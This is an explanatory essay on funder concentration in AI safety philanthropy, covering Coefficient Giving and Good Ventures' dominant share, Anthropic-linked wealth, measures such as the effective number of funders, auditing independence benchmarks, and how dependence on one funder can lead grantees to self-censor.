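# Funder diversity and the independence of AI safety organizations

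## The funders of AI safety organizations and the worry about independence

AI safety organizations study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and try to reduce them. Most are nonprofits that rely on donations. Many do technical research or train researchers, but some do work that can require them to say unwelcome things in public. Evaluators test AI models or review a company's safety claims. Watchdogs, some of them news outlets, track and criticize AI companies. Advocacy groups campaign for laws, policies or limits on AI. Most of the field's philanthropic money comes from one married couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

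Any other donor must therefore ask whether a dollar from a new source is worth more to an evaluator, watchdog or advocacy group than a dollar from its main funder, and by how much. The independence premium is the part of any extra value that comes from making the grantee freer to speak, expressed as a percentage of the gift.

People involved in AI safety funding have given different estimates of how much more outside donors can achieve per dollar than Good Ventures. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Benjamin Todd (2024) called it extreme that grantees often got 80% of their funding from one donor. He thought a donor who helped diversify their funding could probably do somewhat better per dollar than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, stating that the organization's staff can typically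 point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

Neither figure measures the value of independence alone, and the larger one is especially easy to misread that way. Coefficient Giving offers four reasons for the larger figure: Good Ventures declines some good grants; many grantees, especially in policy, need more varied funders; other donors can correct Coefficient's blind spots; and the field as a whole has too little money. Only the need for varied funders bears directly on grantees' freedom to speak. A donor who backs a promising group that Good Ventures has turned down might get triple the value without making any existing grantee more willing to speak out. Coefficient Giving also wants such donors as clients, though it is a little unusual for an adviser to recruit donors by telling them that their next dollar would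 do more good than its biggest client's.

### Who gives the money

Manifund, a platform for small public grants, publishes the most useful public tally, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The totals and percentages come from adding up the bulletin's rows.

| Funder | Whose money | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
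| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz too in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
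| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four small funds | Various | 7 | 33 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | | **72%** | **54%** |

The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018. It mostly designs giving strategies for wealthy people and recommends grants to them. SFF began in 2019 as a way for Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to distribute money through a panel of part-time recommenders. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, uses a similar but faster process. Astralis pools gifts for work in Europe and Asia and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, runs AISTOF to fill urgent gaps. Schmidt Sciences pays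 mainly for academic research. The four small funds are BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

The 72% figure for 2025 is a reasonably solid estimate of the share of funding that Coefficient Giving directed, but it probably overstates the share that came from Good Ventures. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed that year, across all causes, came from other donors. If those donors supplied the same proportion of its AI safety funding, Good Ventures' own money made up nearer 58% of the 2025 total. That proportion is a guess, but Good Ventures supplied more than half under either figure.

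Coefficient's share for 2026 is much less certain. Its planned billion is for catastrophic risks generally, and Berger warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. By November its public database listed about $287 million of 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Three known grants missing from the database add some $240 million. If Coefficient made no further grants and every other funder met its forecast, Coefficient's share would be about 38%. It would be 62% if Coefficient spent the full billion and the OpenAI Foundation, which has yet to publish a list of its AI grants, spent nothing. Estimates for other funders have changed too. The compiler's July estimate for Longview was roughly $350 million, calculated by doubling half a year's growth in a running total. The November figure of $200 million is based on a hiring page that Longview has since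 taken down.

Some money also appears twice because some funders give to other grantmakers. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture, and the sums support this view. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, so a grantee that counts SFF as its alternative to Good Ventures may be counting his fortune twice.

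The growth of the other funders does change the situation. Excluding Coefficient, the listed funders expect their combined funding to rise from $157 million to $852 million in a single year. Rather little of the increase comes from funders new to the subject. The July posting of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time.

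### A recommendation and a grant

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are legally distinct, though grantees tend to talk about "Coefficient money" and "Good Ventures money" as if they were the same thing. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, describes Good Ventures as a foundation with no staff of its own, and Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* uses the phrase "outsourced foundation staff" for the relationship.

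Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how it makes grants. An investigator at Coefficient finds a possible grantee or picks up an application, and typically spends one to three months looking into it. Senior staff then decide whether to back the grant, a step called conditional approval. Next, Coefficient sends a formal recommendation to the organization that would pay for the grant. This may be the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient's own public charity, or one of two outside charities that hold donor-advised funds, which are accounts where a donor gives money up front and later advises on where it should go. The paying organization does the legal checks and makes the formal decision.

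More than 99.5% of grants that pass conditional approval are funded, and most of the exceptions are grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. So in practice Coefficient makes the decision, which often depends on one investigator's judgment.

Besides approving grants, Tuna and Moskovitz influence which proposals Coefficient puts forward to them. Coefficient says that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, and gives some conservative policy groups as an example. Todd was writing just after Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories of work in 2024. A proposal in an excluded category may never get far enough to be counted in the 99.5% figure. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna also chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of Coefficient's staff, and Moskovitz sits on both boards.

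A grantee can therefore lose its funding either because an investigator loses confidence in the work or because the couple loses interest in the whole category. The name on the bank transfer also doesn't reliably show who decided to make the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* has an entry for grantees puzzled by a payment from an organization they have never heard of. The source of a grant also matters when reading charity accounts, because US tax law tests whether a public charity has broad public support. According to the same page, grants from the two outside charities count toward that test and grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not, even when the same investigator recommended both.

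### Whom the organization might need to criticize

People often worry in general terms that funders can influence what their grantees say. This worry is easier to assess if one asks whom a grantee would be criticizing. The target could be the funder, the funder's allies, or frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind).

The first worry is about grantees' criticism of their funder. A grantee may think that Coefficient Giving has the wrong strategy or has neglected some line of research. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) says he has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This is one person's recollection about charities in general, and Lewars acknowledges that he runs a donor advisory and a fund that would gain from a less concentrated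 market. Still, he has a good test for over-concentration, which is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left.

The largest grantees could not have replaced their main funder with others. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, slightly more than all the other funders in the table gave in total in 2025. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, has a two-year grant of over $70 million, which is about as much per year as SFF gave in all of 2025. Several funders could replace the main funder of a group with a $2 million budget if they chose to. Lewars also writes that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other actor in AI safety. That matches the 2025 figures, except for Longview. In the 2026 forecasts, the OpenAI Foundation gives a quarter as much as Coefficient, and Longview gives a fifth as much.

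Criticism of the funder's allies is harder for outsiders to see. The field is small and its people know each other well. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that investigators are "often closely tied" to other funders and grantees. It requires them to list relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors who might overlap with their grants. Berger mentions in his letter that his wife works at MATS, a training program for safety researchers that Coefficient has funded since 2019. Such disclosure is desirable, and it isn't evidence that anyone has punished a critic. But a grantee that wants to argue that a well-liked training program or research agenda is a waste of money has to consider these ties.

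A second funder helps less here than the table might suggest, because some of the same people are involved with several funders. Zhang of AISTOF is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety program. The man who led that program left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. SFF's organizers now ask a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on disputed grants, and the four they have named include the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, both active in the field that SFF funds. The panel has no vote, but a group that had just published an attack on one of the panel's members might still worry about the panel's influence.

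With frontier labs, the question is instead whether the funder or the people behind it stand to lose when a lab looks bad. For evaluators and watchdogs, this usually matters most. The clearest examples are the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic Ventures, whose EA Forum page lists early investments in Anthropic.

The three targets can conflict. If an evaluator gets 80% of its income from Good Ventures, and the OpenAI Foundation gives it enough to bring that down to 50%, the evaluator becomes more independent by any simple count of funders, and it can disagree with Coefficient at less risk. But it also has a new large funder whose assets depend on one of the companies it tests, which looks like a bad trade if its job is to test that company's models. The same offer would mostly help a group that trains researchers. A donor with no holdings in any lab and outside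 the field's social circle helps with all three targets, which is a reason to expect a higher premium on that donor's gift than on most of the new money in the 2026 column.

### Being independent and being seen as independent

Auditors have long dealt with a version of this problem. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) requires people who audit government programs to have two kinds of independence, and an auditor can have either one without the other. Independence of mind is a state of mind that lets auditors work without influences that compromise their professional judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that something had compromised their integrity, objectivity or skepticism.

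GAO's standard carries over to AI evaluators fairly well. One of its examples of a threat to independence is undue dependence on income from the entity under audit, which for an evaluator means a frontier lab. GAO also distinguishes the party that requests an audit from the party whose conduct is at issue, and its independence rules apply to the auditor's relationship with the latter. On that reasoning, a foundation can acceptably fund tests of a lab's model as long as it is truly separate from the lab. It would stop being an acceptable funder if it pressured the evaluator, because GAO separately lists outside pressure as a threat to independence, including threatening to replace an auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of whole AI companies, similarly treats auditor independence as a requirement that should stay fixed while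 the scope of audits changes.

For advocacy groups and think tanks, appearance can matter even when nobody doubts their judgment. Coefficient Giving observes that right-of-center groups benefit from funders who are recognizably right of center, and groups that work on European policy benefit from recognizably European ones. Todd makes the same point about think tanks outside the United States, many of which do not want to look controlled by an American organization. Such a think tank might publish the same paper with or without Good Ventures' money, but its own government might listen only if it had not taken that money. A local donor's gift would then be worth considerably more than the same amount from Good Ventures.

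The opposite case is less comfortable for donors because it is hard to detect. An organization can list ten funders on its website and appear independent to every outside observer, yet soften its reports because all ten belong to the same circle. GAO's imaginary observer is supposed to weigh all the relevant facts, including any safeguards. For an AI safety group, those facts would have to include what fraction of its income each funder supplies, whose fortune each funder's money comes from, and when the largest grant comes up for renewal.

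## Measuring how far an organization depends on one source of money

A board member can get most of these facts from the organization's own accounts, while an outside donor has to ask for them or piece them together from public records. Both need to list the income by source, calculate how concentrated it is, find out whose money each funder is giving, and then ask whether anyone could replace the largest funder if it left.

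### Listing the income

The list needs one row per funder, with the amount, the years it covers and the date it ends. If the organization won't supply one, its US tax return (Form 990) is a fairly poor substitute. The form gives total contributions, but public charities may black out the names of their large donors before releasing it.

Funders' records are easier to work from. Private foundations such as the Good Ventures Foundation have to name every grantee in their tax returns. Coefficient Giving and SFF publish their grants online. Charities that hold donor-advised funds list their larger grants, but not whose account each one came from. Any income these records don't explain is of unknown origin, and if there is a lot of it, the calculations below give only a range.

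US accounting rules generally make a charity record an unconditional multi-year grant in full in the year the funder promises it. A group with a three-year grant can therefore look wholly dependent on that funder in the first year and independent of it in the next two, so it is better to spread each grant over the years it covers. Fees are income too, so an evaluator that does paid work for a frontier lab should give the lab its own row and note any free computing or model access beside it. Public records also lag. Coefficient's database, for example, is missing some grants.

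### The largest share and the effective number

The largest funder share is the natural figure to look at first. The effective number of funders adds information about everyone else. With the funder shares written as fractions, it is:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Squaring each funder's share of an organization's income and adding the squares gives the chance that two dollars drawn at random from that income came from the same funder. Competition authorities use the same measure, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge how far a few firms dominate a market.

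Take an organization with five funders.

| Funder | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.1600 |
| B | 20% | 0.0400 |
| C | 15% | 0.0225 |
| D | 15% | 0.0225 |
| E | 10% | 0.0100 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **0.2550** |

One divided by 0.255 is 3.9, so the organization's income is about as concentrated as if it had four equal funders. If A, C and D all ultimately get their money from people with a large stake in the same lab, and are counted as one source, that source supplies 70%. The squared shares are then 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and the effective number of funders falls to 1.9.

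The effective number can mislead on its own. An organization with one donor at 50% and fifty donors at 1% each also scores 3.9, but its position is quite different, because losing the largest donor would halve its income and losing any other would reduce it by only 1%. Reports that give the effective number should also give the largest donor's share.

The 1.9 is also a worst case, since it treats three funders as one. To count the overlap only in part, one can multiply the two shares of each pair of linked funders, double the result, scale it by a number between 0 (they decide separately) and 1 (they act as one), and add it to the original 0.255 before dividing. With the scale set at one half, the example comes to 2.5. Nobody knows the right setting, and it surely varies with the subject. Three investors in a lab might react the same way to a report that hurts the lab's share price but have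 completely different opinions about a training program.

### Finding the money behind the funders

Analysts should split a grant from a pooled fund in proportion to each donor's contribution. If one person supplied 60% of a fund, a $1 million grant from it counts as $600,000 from that person. An adviser such as Longview uses its own judgment to direct a client's money, so it makes sense to run the calculation twice, once by who chose the grants and once by whose money funded them.

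Counting decision-makers and counting fortunes can give very different results. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the news outlet's primary funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient Giving and Longview are two decision-makers, but whether their money comes from two fortunes depends on which of Longview's clients paid.

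Anthropic is the common source that matters most for evaluators and watchdogs. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists four other investors: Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic. All four except McClave now back funders in Manifund's table.

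If each grantmaker in that table counts as a separate funder, the AI safety field had an effective number of 1.8 funders in 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 imply 3.0. Funders backed by one of the 2021 investors accounted for 86% of the 2025 total and 66% of the 2026 forecast, if Lightcone Commons is included. Counting them as one source cuts the effective number to 1.3 for 2025 and 2.1 for 2026. These figures overstate the link, partly because some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors, and because an investment made in 2021 may no longer exist.

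FTX's stake in Anthropic is the clearest example of a holding that a funder no longer has. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, whose foundation was briefly a major funder of AI safety, put $500 million into Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that the stake sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers. Each of the other holdings is therefore worth checking to see whether it is still held.

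Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. The stake would now be worth billions. Moskovitz had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

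The transfer addresses the couple's personal gain, as intended, but it is less helpful to a grantee trying to fill in its table. If the unnamed nonprofit pays for AI safety work, directly or through Coefficient, the field's dominant funder has more to give when Anthropic prospers, and grantees cannot tell whether their grants are partly Anthropic money. Until the couple name the nonprofit, a cautious evaluator should probably assume that Good Ventures still has an indirect interest in the company.

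Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article drawing on Forbes, reports that Anthropic made Tallinn a billionaire, so he has either kept a large part of his stake or sold it at a large profit. Schmidt and Macroscopic bought shares in the 2021 deal, but a grantee would have to ask them what they hold today.

These investors' public statements give some reason not to count them as a single source acting for Anthropic. Moskovitz told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn said that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and that this plan had failed. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that in December 2026 he called for a halt to AI training, with existing models staying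 in use. A person can own part of a lab and still publicly support measures that would cost it money. Grantees may still be unsure how such a person would react to a damaging report on that particular lab.

### Personal ties

The formula leaves out ties that involve no payment to the grantee. The best-known example is that of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving with Moskovitz and Tuna. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Mathews and Goldman report that he worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models.

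According to Transformer, Karnofsky led the development of the version of the policy that Anthropic announced in February 2026. It recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. An evaluator that gets most of its income from Coefficient could therefore review Anthropic's claims under a policy that Coefficient's co-founder helped write. The evaluator might still do the job well, but a reasonable outsider would want to know about the connection, and a table of funder shares would not show it. The ties belong in a note next to the table, with names and dates.

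### Anthropic's new donors

Anthropic's stock-market debut on November 19, 2026 could make this common source far bigger. Each of the company's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price of $83 a share, those pledges are worth $112 billion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports the same total.

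The pledged sum is about 60 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Presumably most of it will go to other causes, such as global health. But if the founders put 1% of the pledged sum into AI safety each year, they would give $1.1 billion a year, more than all the listed funders except Coefficient combined expect to give in 2026. They might also give slowly, or less than they promised. Karnofsky has described his wife's pledge as not legally binding.

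Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, puts Anthropic employees' equity at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of equity with shares of its own. According to AsiaOne, many of them cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. A grantee's accounts may therefore show little dependence on Anthropic money in 2026 even if they will show a lot in 2027, so a board should calculate its organization's dependence using expected income as well as past income.

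Much of the money from Anthropic employees will reach grantees under the names of intermediaries. Transformer expected in March 2026 that Coefficient, Longview and the Astralis Foundation would all benefit from staff giving, although Astralis refuses money from lab employees. Anthropic also works with companies that run donor-advised funds, so a grantee may see only the name of the charity that holds the account. A group with new grants from Coefficient, Longview and a donor-advised fund in 2027 might think it has diversified, even though Anthropic employees funded all three grants. The only way to find out is to ask each intermediary where its money came from. Some evaluators already refuse certain gifts from lab staff, and they will need this information to apply their own rules.

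Anthropic is also becoming a donor itself. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that AsiaOne gives, the initial 5% would be worth $75 billion. The fund may make large donations to nonprofits, but Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, the table should list any grant from it as money from Anthropic itself.

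Gifts from individual employees are harder to classify. A hundred engineers who give separately count as a hundred donors when assessing the risk that someone will object to a report, since most of them will never read it and no single donor matters much. But they count as one source when assessing the risk that Anthropic's shares collapse. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13%. Regardless of anyone's motives, this risk links the employees, the founders, Tallinn and the unnamed nonprofit more closely than their opinions do.

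### Whether anyone could replace the largest funder

Lewars's replaceability test depends more than any other step on actual amounts of money rather than percentages. An evaluator has to know how much funding the organization would lose each year, how long it could run on its reserves, and how much more other funders could give.

Suppose the organization with five funders spends $5 million a year. If funder A left, it would lose $2 million, which either SFF or AISTOF could replace with 5% or less of what it expects to give in 2026. An organization with the same five shares and a budget of $80 million would need to replace $32 million, half of what SFF expects to give that year. Both organizations score 3.9, but only the smaller one could readily find a replacement for A.

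Reserves matter because a new funder can take months to investigate and approve a grant. A group with three months of savings could run out of money before a willing new funder finished that process.

The answer also depends on why the funder left. Other funders have no reason to stay away if it ran short of money, but if it lost confidence in the grantee, they will want to know why, and in a field this small they will probably find out. When a funder abandons a whole category of work, as Good Ventures did with several in 2024, all the grantees in that category approach the same few alternatives at once. A group that could easily find new funding if it were the only one looking may then have to compete with many others, so the right comparison is between the whole category's lost income and how much other funders can spare.

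Suppose instead that A withdrew its funding because of a report criticizing the lab in which A, C and D all have stakes. C and D would then be unlikely to replace A's money, and they might withdraw their own grants too. The $5 million organization would have to plan for losing $3.5 million rather than $2 million.

If that lab is Anthropic, the funders in Manifund's table with no backer from the 2021 round expect to give $623 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of this, and an organization that criticizes labs in general might not want to rely on it. The remaining $373 million is plenty for a group that needs $3.5 million, but an organization the size of Redwood Research, with a Coefficient grant worth about $35 million a year, would need almost a tenth of it. This is one reason to want new large funders as well as more small ones.

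### Benchmarks from auditing and charity law

There is no accepted limit on how much an AI safety organization can depend on one source of money, but auditors and tax authorities have had to choose thresholds for related purposes.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code that many national accounting bodies adopt or adapt. If a client that is a listed company, bank or similar institution supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell those who oversee the client's accounts and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues an opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the client. For other clients, the threshold is 30% and leads to a review after five years. The UK's Financial Reporting Council is stricter and bars British firms from auditing a listed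 company that regularly supplies more than 10% of their fees.

These limits exist because an auditor's client pays for the audit and is also its subject. The closest match in AI safety is an evaluator's income from a lab whose models it tests, and 15% seems a sensible ceiling for that income. The ceiling fits a foundation grant much less well. If Good Ventures pays for tests of a Google model, the funder is not the one being tested. If the model is Anthropic's, Good Ventures' indirect interest in Anthropic makes the match closer, but still not exact.

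A 15% limit is also harder for nonprofits to meet. An organization needs at least seven funders to keep each one at or below 15% of its income. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients can meet the limit easily, but a young evaluator with a staff of ten would have to spend a great deal of time raising money. The auditors' idea of responding in stages, with outside review before a forced separation, would probably suit nonprofits better than their percentages.

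The US public support test separates public charities from private foundations, which face tighter rules because a single family or company often controls them. Under the main version, a charity passes if at least one third of its support over five years comes from the public. Gifts from any one person or private foundation count as public only up to 2% of total support, while grants from government and from most other public charities count in full. A charity that falls short can still qualify with at least 10% public support if other facts favor it, such as a board that represents the community.

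This makes the test a poor measure of dependence on one funder. An organization can pass with two thirds of its income from one billionaire if the rest comes in small gifts. The result also depends on how the money is given. If all five funders in the earlier example are private foundations, each counts for only 2%, so public support is 10%, well short of a third. If A instead gives its 40% through a donor-advised fund at a public charity, that money counts in full, public support rises to 48%, and the organization passes, even though the same person supplied the 40% in both cases. The Internal Revenue Service said in 2017 that it was considering a rule that would trace such gifts back to the original donor.

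## How dependence on a funder can limit what an organization says

An organization that gets a large share of its money from one funder may have a reason to keep quiet, but the share alone doesn't show that it has. Funding can limit what an organization says through written conditions on a grant or the fear of losing the next one. It can also do so because funders prefer grantees who already agree with them, because those grantees grow faster, and because funders and grantees share friends, careers and a worldview. Having more funders helps most with the fear of losing a grant. It does little about the other limits unless the new funders think differently from the old ones.

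### Written conditions

A funding contract can directly restrict what an organization says. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models, with OpenAI's money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the group needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI did not agree until around the launch of its o3 model the following month. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know about the arrangement. Epoch accepted some of the blame because the contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the group should have negotiated harder for the right to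 be open with the contributors.

Outsiders may not know that a grant agreement lets the funder approve or delay what the organization publishes, because the grantee may not be free to reveal even who the funder is. A donor can ask to see the agreement, or ask the organization to confirm in writing that no funder has this power. Having other funders doesn't release the organization from a clause it has already signed, but it does make the next one easier to refuse.

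Generous grant terms can give a recipient more freedom without ending its dependence on the funder. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, including local news organizations. Recipients may use any AI tool or none. A recipient that is free to criticize OpenAI may still hold back because it hopes for another grant next year.

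### Fear of losing the next grant

Self-censorship means withholding a true and relevant statement for fear of losing money or access, without being told to. In a simple model, an organization speaks when:

value of speaking > chance of losing the funder × money it could not replace

The value of speaking is the amount the organization would give up from its budget to publish the statement. Suppose the organization has a budget of $10 million a year, values the statement at $300,000, and faces a 10% chance that publishing it will drive away the funder who might object.

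| Who might leave | Share of income | Replaceable part | Money lost for good | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant funder | 80% | One quarter | $6 million | $600,000 | Silent |
| A smaller main funder | 30% | Half | $1.5 million | $150,000 | Speaks |
| Three funders, all together | 80% | One quarter | $6 million | $600,000 | Silent |

Most of the improvement between the first two rows comes from the funder's lower share. Cutting that share to 30% while still replacing only a quarter of the lost funding would reduce the expected loss to $225,000, low enough for the organization to speak. Keeping the share at 80% and replacing half would reduce the loss only to $400,000, which is still too high.

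Nobody knows the real chance that a grantee will lose a funder by speaking out, so the grantee acts on its own guess. It stays silent if it puts the chance above 5% for the dominant funder, but keeps speaking until its guess reaches 20% for the smaller one. A funder that would never punish a critic can therefore unknowingly silence a nervous grantee.

Self-censorship is hard to see from outside. Blasco, Pin and Sobbrio (2011), in *Paying Positive to Go Negative*, describe an earlier economic model in which an advertiser who can commit to pulling its ads may get a news outlet to drop an unfavorable story. If the threat works, the advertiser never has to carry it out. So the absence of punished critics is weak evidence that grantees feel free to criticize their funders. Better signs of self-censorship would be an evaluator that criticizes every lab except one, or staff who become much blunter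 after they leave.

The model is crude. An organization that loses 80% of its income might have to close, which is worse than the dollar loss alone. However, an evaluator known for blunt reports may attract new donors, and one that hides a finding may lose its reputation if the finding becomes public.

### The funder's own account

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, wrote in an essay that potential grantees often fear that criticism will jeopardize their funding, and that by default it didn't get much pushback. It also said that its casual remarks carried too much weight. If staff said an activity sounded good, a grantee would occasionally submit a major proposal to do it, despite believing, for good reasons, that it was a bad idea.

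The essay shared the guidance it gave its staff:

- Send grantees a periodic survey that they can answer anonymously.
- Ask for criticism in ways that make it easy to give, such as what people would complain about by the water cooler.
- Make some tangible change in response where possible, so that critics feel rewarded.
- Label passing thoughts as passing thoughts, and defer to the grantee's judgment.
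- Get approval before expressing strong interest in a possible grant.
- Tell grantees their real chances of renewal and the criteria for it.

A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy pay prizes to the grantees who had most changed its mind. Open Philanthropy replied that getting such rewards right could take a fair amount of work, and that it often wanted smaller comments about its processes.

Most of this guidance concerns private criticism of the funder. An anonymous survey doesn't help an evaluator that wants to publish a damaging report under its own name. Telling grantees their honest odds of renewal is more useful, because it replaces their guess with the funder's estimate. But the essay also says that staff often have to withhold how interested they are to avoid raising false hopes, and grantees who aren't told will go back to guessing.

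One funder advises seeking out critics who are "too powerful to care what we think". By looking for candor among people who don't need its money, the funder more or less concedes that depending on it makes people less candid.

### When other funders would take the same offense

The funder's practices can lower the chance of losing a grant, or at least the grantee's estimate of it. A wider funding base lowers the amount at stake, but the $150,000 figure in the table holds only if the statement puts no other funder's money at risk. Suppose that, besides the 30% funder, two others give 25% each and all three would withdraw over the same report. Together they supply 80% of the funding. If the organization could replace a quarter of that, the expected loss would again be $600,000, so diversifying would not have reduced it.

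The organization might stay silent even if the three funders decided separately. If each had a 10% chance of leaving and the organization could replace half of each grant, the expected loss would be $400,000. Dividing income among funders who are equally likely to leave over the report does reduce the chance of losing all three from 10% to 0.1%. That may be enough for a board that worries more about closing than about shrinking, but the organization gets the full benefit of having several funders only if they don't mind the report.

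When one funder decides to stop supporting an organization, other funders can also find out. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Agreement Provisions* require grantees to tell the foundation promptly when another significant funder gives notice that it is ending its support.

Whether funders object to the same statements depends on the subject. Blasco and colleagues model a news outlet that learns about defects in its advertisers' products. When the products tend to share the same defects, as cigarettes do, every advertiser wants the outlet to keep quiet. When quality varies separately, as with mobile phones, a company with a good product gains from bad news about a rival, and the outlet reports more accurately. The analogy to AI evaluators is loose, because an evaluator shouldn't sell bad news to a lab's competitors, but an evaluator's funders can also share an interest in keeping it quiet.

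Redwood Research relies heavily on Coefficient's money. It investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The known AI lab stake linked to Coefficient's main donors is in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so those donors had little to lose from a finding that damaged OpenAI. A call to halt all frontier training would threaten both companies. An evaluator with two funders, one tied to each lab, might therefore speak more freely about a single lab's mistakes than about the whole industry.

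Funders can also run short together without taking offense at all. Stan ties Coefficient's next wave of money to two AI stock-market listings.

### Choosing grantees who already agree

Even when no grantee self-censors, funders can create a selection effect by choosing grantees who already agree with them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can bias the study of their own products this way, by funding earnest researchers whose work happens to suit them and then not interfering.

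Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a disagreement among heart specialists around 1980 about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard tested drugs by counting deaths, which takes years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. Morganroth's views didn't change after he took the money, but the quicker measure gradually became standard. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

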